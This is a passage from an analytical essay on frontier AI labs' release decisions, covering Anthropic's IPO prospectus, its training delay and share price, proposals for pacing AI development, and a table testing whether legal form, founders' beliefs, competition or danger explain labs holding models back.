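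NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will recognise every capability it should restrict. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* adds that the company might develop models too quickly to put adequate safeguards in place. These warnings are partly routine, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, saying that such long lists are common.

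Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust were experts in fields such as AI safety and national security, and that the Trust would generally have no shareholder vote except to elect directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the full document that the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

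It isn't clear whether the trustees had anything to do with the training delay. Amodei wrote "we recently decided", which could mean the managers, the board or both. Anthropic made the decision before 26 October, while it was still a private company, and the decision still stood when Amodei described it eleven days after the listing. The listing therefore didn't cause the delay and so far hasn't reversed it, but eleven days is too short to show much more.

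The six-week delay also went beyond what Anthropic had promised. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause alone, and Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that it would not slow frontier development on its own. The delay was a small exception to that position, and it may have been easier because OpenAI was slowing down too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn, and thought that Chinese labs were falling behind because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. But Google was releasing a new model every week or two, so Anthropic could not count on all its rivals to wait.

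### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45. One day's price is not enough evidence to conclude that investors reward caution, or even that the stock market puts no pressure on Anthropic to hurry.

The wider market rose too, though by much less. Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026) reports gains of 0.65% for the S&P 500 and 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite. AI-related shares rose more. Alphabet, which had announced no pause, gained more than 7%, and the Philadelphia index of chip companies rose 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes the day as part of a recovery from a selloff in which Anthropic fell below its offer price of $83.

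Economists usually separate the effect of a company's own news from that of the market by estimating how strongly its shares normally move with the market. If Anthropic's shares typically moved three times as far as the Nasdaq, the market would account for about 4.4 points of the rise and leave more than 11 unexplained. But nobody knows the right multiple, since 30 November was only the stock's seventh day of trading. The price also moved sharply for other reasons, falling 6.5% on 24 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Headed for the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

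Even so, a gap that large probably had something to do with Anthropic itself. The difficulty is that several things happened to Anthropic at once:

- MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, added the stock to its global indexes at the close that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds which track an index must then buy the shares. MSCI had announced this beforehand, so some of the effect may have come earlier.
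- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.
- The essay contained much besides the delay, including proposals for laws that might burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

The shares had started to rise before the news was widely known. AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) shows them up 3.8% in Germany at about 12:20 local time, nearly three hours before Axios reported on the essay. They opened about 7% higher in New York, and more than half of the day's gain came after the open.

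The prospectus had also disclosed the delay five weeks before 30 November, so the share price should already have reflected most of its effect. On 30 November investors learned only the delay's length and the steps around it. The share sale is better evidence of what they would tolerate. With the delay disclosed, they bought about 980 million shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion before the banks took up extra shares. It is unclear, however, how many buyers noticed the delay among 93 pages of risks.

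A rising share price wouldn't rule out investor pressure. Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so they are more likely to have influence when the company needs money. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If growth disappoints, Anthropic may have to sell more shares, and a low price would then make every delay harder to afford. This pressure would show over several quarters, most clearly if Anthropic cut a safety delay short after a rival's launch and a fall in its share price.

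### Whether future models should leave the labs

Axios reported on 24 November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models in-house. Anthropic replied that this would not remove the risk, and it is right about one danger that release rules miss, which is that a lab can use an unreleased model to design a better one. If it keeps doing this, its private models may move far ahead of anything outsiders have tested. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors without people, recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", but a milder form is under way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It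 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Internal use also makes caution harder to recognise. A lab that withholds its best model for safety reasons looks careful if judged only by its releases, but it may be extending its lead if its staff are using that model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a first attempt to limit this. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Two weeks is short, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

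### Proposals for shared limits

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so many people in the industry wanted all the labs to slow down together. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the labs needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions after each accident.

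The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps Amodei proposed in his September essay. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee so they could check whether it followed its own rules. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman said he agreed that labs needed to pace frontier AI development.

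By November Amodei wanted a law with five elements, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would let an authority block the training or release of a model that reached a danger threshold without matching safeguards. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, a longer wait than under Anthropic's own rule.

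OpenAI published its own statement on the same day, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the statement contains no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. The statement is therefore much less demanding than Amodei's proposal, because a lab could sign it and change nothing until it believed it was about to lose control.

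Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the first of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators, but wrote that the labs were not giving the evaluators the full access promised, partly because the labs had intellectual property to hide. He also doubted that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. Anthropic had written one framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its own decisions.

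Other critics worry about who would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that rules only a rich lab can afford to follow would let established companies keep new competitors out, and that Amodei did not say how to control the officials in charge. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most small companies but not a challenger trying to catch up.

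Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason for suspicion. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part, and Amodei now writes in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

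## Founders' beliefs or legal form: cases that separate them

Anthropic's founders made the company a public benefit corporation, planned its trust and then held back the first Claude. Their caution could have come from the legal form or from the convictions that made them choose it. Founders who fear AI are more likely both to choose a form that protects a mission and to release models carefully. Because of this selection bias, labs with such forms would look more cautious even if the form had no effect.

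Labs aren't assigned legal forms at random, so the effect of legal form is hard to separate from that of founders' beliefs. The best available evidence comes from people who kept their views while working under different legal forms, and from founders whose company's legal form didn't match their stated beliefs.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Eleven people wrote OpenAI's two announcements about GPT-2, published in February and May 2019. By February 2022 five of them worked at Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez. Clark and Askell were also two of the four main contributors to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the staged release.

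At Anthropic, all five co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They argued that developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not which particular abilities it will have, so the effects of deploying it are hard to anticipate. The paper appeared shortly before Anthropic trained the version of Claude that it withheld, so the paper is better evidence of what the group believed than the explanations Amodei gave years later.

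Members of this group helped to hold back one model at a nonprofit and another at a public benefit corporation. After they left OpenAI, it launched ChatGPT under the same capped-profit structure it had when they were there. This suggests that their beliefs mattered more than either lab's legal form.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever and Miles Brundage also wrote the February announcement, and both were still at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, with Sutskever on the nonprofit's board. Worry evidently affects a release only when the worried people have authority over it. Both labs also had legal forms that protect a mission, so the group's move between them doesn't show what the group would have done at an ordinary company.

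The founders' beliefs did not keep Anthropic equally cautious over time. Under the same founders, it released a frontier model in 2024 and dropped its pledge to pause in 2026. NDTV reported that Amodei called the 2022 decision a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic had a temporary edge and chose not to use it. He does not seem to have considered it a rule for every later model.

OpenAI became more cautious again without the people who had left. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" if it lacked confidence in safety, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Pachocki was not one of the eleven. The leaders of almost any lab may talk this way if a model is dangerous enough.

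### A worried founder with an ordinary company

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped in the failed attempt to remove Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported Sutskever as saying that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then".

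SSI is a better case than Anthropic for separating founders' beliefs from legal form, because it took venture capital and has not announced a nonprofit parent, a trust or a public-benefit charter. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. SSI has about 50 employees, and in more than two years it has released no model, product or paper. This suggests that a lab can take venture capital and still hold back releases without a special legal form.

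The company may have avoided the problem by choosing its investors carefully. The founders wrote that their "team, investors, and business model are all aligned" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A columnist for The Information advised backers to think of their money as a donation, since the founders had no plan for revenue and said so. Investors who accept those terms have little reason to complain later. The funding deal may therefore give the founders some of the protection from investors that a charter provides at other labs.

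SSI's silence may not reflect caution about releasing models, though, because outsiders don't know whether it has a model worth releasing. Many young labs have not released a commercial product. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs, of which less than 35% had done so.

Sutskever has also become less sure that SSI should go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the "rat race", in which companies face difficult trade-offs. But he said the work might take longer than he had hoped, and he now thought it more important to deploy AI gradually, because even most people who work on it can't imagine how powerful it will be until they see it. He added that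 any plan would include a gradual release. Concern about safety can therefore lead a founder to release a model early.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI might be close to unveiling its first model, but no launch followed.

### Musk's openness and xAI's record

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had made its own advanced models open source. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

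By then xAI had published the weights of Grok-1 and, after moving on to newer models, those of Grok 2.5. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* reported that when xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he confirmed on X that xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly (2026). xAI still hadn't done so that summer, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a weak source that relays a Reddit discussion. Grok 3 was more than a year old by then, so publishing it would probably have cost xAI few sales.

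Musk has run xAI under all its legal forms. xAI published Grok-1, then its newest model, while it was a benefit corporation, but it has kept its newest models closed since. Musk's stated belief in openness can't explain this shift. The change of legal form might, but commercial interest seems more likely, because a company that hopes to take the lead has good reason to sell its best model. In September 2026, Musk ranked his AI business third in agentic coding and said it might take the lead in about six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026).

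OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had never been committed to openness or to the nonprofit form. One of them, Savitt, told jurors that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI and more than half of its ownership, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Another asked why Musk hadn't founded xAI as an open-source nonprofit if he thought that form was necessary, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The lawyers were paid to discredit Musk, but some of their evidence is hard to dismiss. In one old email exchange, someone suggested that OpenAI become less open as AI advanced, and Musk answered "yup". The jury sided with OpenAI, but OpenAI had also argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show what jurors thought of his beliefs.

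Musk has also long warned that AI is dangerous. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for a pause in the development of giant models, shortly before he incorporated xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt implied Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge. xAI sold access to Grok 4 immediately in 2025 and kept the weights, although acting on Musk's belief in openness would have meant publishing them and acting on his fear of AI would have meant waiting.

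### The best case for legal form

Legal form could still influence releases in at least three ways that comparing founders would not reveal.

A legal form that protects a lab's mission may attract people who care about that mission, and they can then raise objections, refuse to sign off on a model or threaten to leave. Five of the GPT-2 group had chosen to work at a nonprofit before they moved to Anthropic, and its nonprofit form may have been part of the appeal. But a founder's reputation attracts the same people. It would be better evidence if, of two labs with equally worried founders, the one with the more protective form consistently recruited more cautious staff, or if many employees resigned after a change of form and gave it as their reason.

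The wider legal discretion of a public benefit corporation can also protect a founder from investors. To show that this protection mattered, we would need minutes or testimony in which investors demanded a release and the board used the charter to refuse. No such record exists for Anthropic's 2022 decision. The charter may have discouraged investors from complaining, or they may have agreed with the founders anyway.

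Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally asked for a delay is the most direct evidence that legal form matters, because it shows a body with a legal mandate affecting releases. But Altman might have agreed to wait even if the committee had only been able to advise him.

A legal form such as a trust can also outlast the founder, which may be the strongest argument for having one. Ordinary share ownership can outlast the founder too, but it passes to whoever inherits or buys the shares. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Trustees can instead choose successors for their commitment to the mission. A lab would provide evidence that its legal form matters apart from its founder's beliefs if it kept holding back comparable models under the same rules after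 someone less worried about risk replaced the founder.

None of the main labs has passed out of its founders' control while keeping the same legal form. OpenAI lost Sutskever and the group that founded Anthropic while its form stayed the same, but Altman remained chief executive apart from a few days in 2023. At SSI, Gross left for Meta in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive, so the founder with the strongest public views gained authority. Page and Brin no longer run Google but still hold most of its votes. Anthropic's Trust gains power when most of the founders have gone, so the company will eventually provide a good test.

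### Twenty decisions compared

The table covers twenty decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for which there is some evidence of why they were made. Decisions that showed caution about release are marked "held back", and all others are marked "went ahead". A founder's view counts only if it dates from before the decision, and at Google only the views of Page and Brin count.

| Decision | Legal form | Position | Founders' stated view | Outcome |
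|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-2, 2019 | Nonprofit, then capped-profit | Leader | Caution | Held back |
| OpenAI: GPT-3, 2020 | Capped-profit | Leader | Caution | Held back |
| Google: Meena and LaMDA, 2020–22 | Listed company's subsidiary | Leader | Unclear | Held back |
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022 | Public benefit corporation | Unclear | Caution | Held back |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, 2022 | Capped-profit | Leader | Caution | Went ahead |
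| Meta: first Llama, 2023 | Listed | Challenger | Unclear | Held back |
| Google: Bard, 2023 | Listed company's subsidiary | Challenger | Unclear | Went ahead |
| Meta: Llama 2, 2023 | Listed | Challenger | Unclear | Went ahead |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Public benefit corporation with trust | Challenger | Caution | Went ahead |
| xAI: Grok-1 weights, 2024 | Benefit corporation | Challenger | Mixed | Went ahead |
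| Meta: Llama 3.1, 2024 | Listed | Challenger | Openness | Went ahead |
| xAI: Grok 4, 2025 | Ordinary company | Challenger | Mixed | Went ahead |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss, 2025 | Capped-profit | Challenger in open models | Openness | Held back |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, 2026 | Public benefit corporation with trust | Leader | Caution | Held back |
| Meta: Muse Spark, 2026 | Listed | Challenger | Caution | Held back |
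| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit | Leader | Caution | Held back |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit | Leader | Caution | Held back |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Listed company's subsidiary | Challenger | Less caution | Held back |
| Meta: Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Listed | Challenger | Openness | Went ahead |
| Anthropic: newer models, late 2026 | Public benefit corporation with trust | Leader | Caution | Held back |

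Anthropic is listed as a challenger in 2024 because it had fewer customers than OpenAI, even though its model was arguably the best. The "less caution" entry for Google refers to Brin's remark that the company had been too scared to release its chatbot. Muse Spark Open trailed even three other open models, all Chinese, on a coding test mentioned in The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

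The table leaves out SSI because it may have had nothing to release. It also leaves out OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. The decision is therefore evidence that outside pressure affects releases, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI would have done on its own.

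Each explanation needs a simple rule before anyone can count its successes:

- Legal form predicts holding back at nonprofits, companies under a nonprofit and benefit corporations of either kind, and going ahead at the rest.
- Competitive position predicts holding back by leaders and going ahead by challengers.
- Founders' beliefs predict whatever the founders had said they favoured.
- Danger predicts going ahead before 2026, when the labs had little evidence that these models could help cause a catastrophe, and holding back afterwards. Grok 4 doesn't count, because xAI published its test results late.
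- Outside pressure predicts holding back for the first two Llama models, which followed the Galactica criticism and the senators' letter, and for every release from September 2026. It predicts going ahead otherwise.

Six of the cases could easily be classified differently, and four of those changes would support competitive position as the explanation. ChatGPT could count as a challenger's release, because OpenAI feared that Anthropic would launch first. gpt-oss could count as going ahead, because OpenAI delayed it for only three weeks and then published the weights. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard length, but that research on social effects generally takes at least several weeks. Muse Spark could also count as going ahead if Meta mainly wanted revenue, and so could Argon if Google hadn't finished its model.

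The other two changes would hurt competitive position. OpenAI may have kept GPT-3 in a private beta because it couldn't serve everyone, and Anthropic could be considered a leader in 2024 because its model was strong.

| Explanation | Correct as classified | Correct by always guessing "held back" | With the first four changes | With the other two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
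| Competitive position | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Founders' beliefs | 10 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Danger of the model | 12 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Outside pressure | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

With the cases classified as they are here, competitive position predicts release decisions best, but only by a small margin, and its score ranges from 12 to 18 depending on six judgement calls. Legal form predicts one more decision correctly than guessing "held back" every time, and founders' beliefs do no better than that guess. Danger is a poor predictor before 2026 but a good one afterwards, when it predicts six of seven decisions correctly.

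Comparing each lab with its own past is more revealing. In the table, four labs switch between holding back and going ahead a total of nine times. In eight of those switches, the lab's legal form did not change. In the ninth, Anthropic acquired its trust between the first Claude and Claude 3 Opus, then became *less* cautious.

Competitive position doesn't explain most of the switches either. It clearly changed in the predicted direction only twice, for Bard and Mythos Preview. Greater danger fits three switches: Mythos Preview, Muse Spark and Argon. A change in the founder's stated view fits two, both at Meta. Zuckerberg warned about openness before he closed Muse Spark and argued for it before he opened a later version. But his views and Meta's interests changed at about the same time.

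All these counts come from five labs and a few people. The decisions aren't independent, since OpenAI made two of them within a month. Whoever classifies the decisions also already knows how each one turned out.

The table also omits dangerous models that companies dropped without saying so. Labs that advertise a mission gain more from publicising their restraint, so ordinary companies probably account for a disproportionate share of the missing cases. Relying on stated motives may bias the table in the same direction. A decision counts as cautious only if the lab gave a safety reason, and a lab with a public mission has more reason to cite safety for a delay that another company would attribute to quality. Both biases would make legal form look more important than it is.
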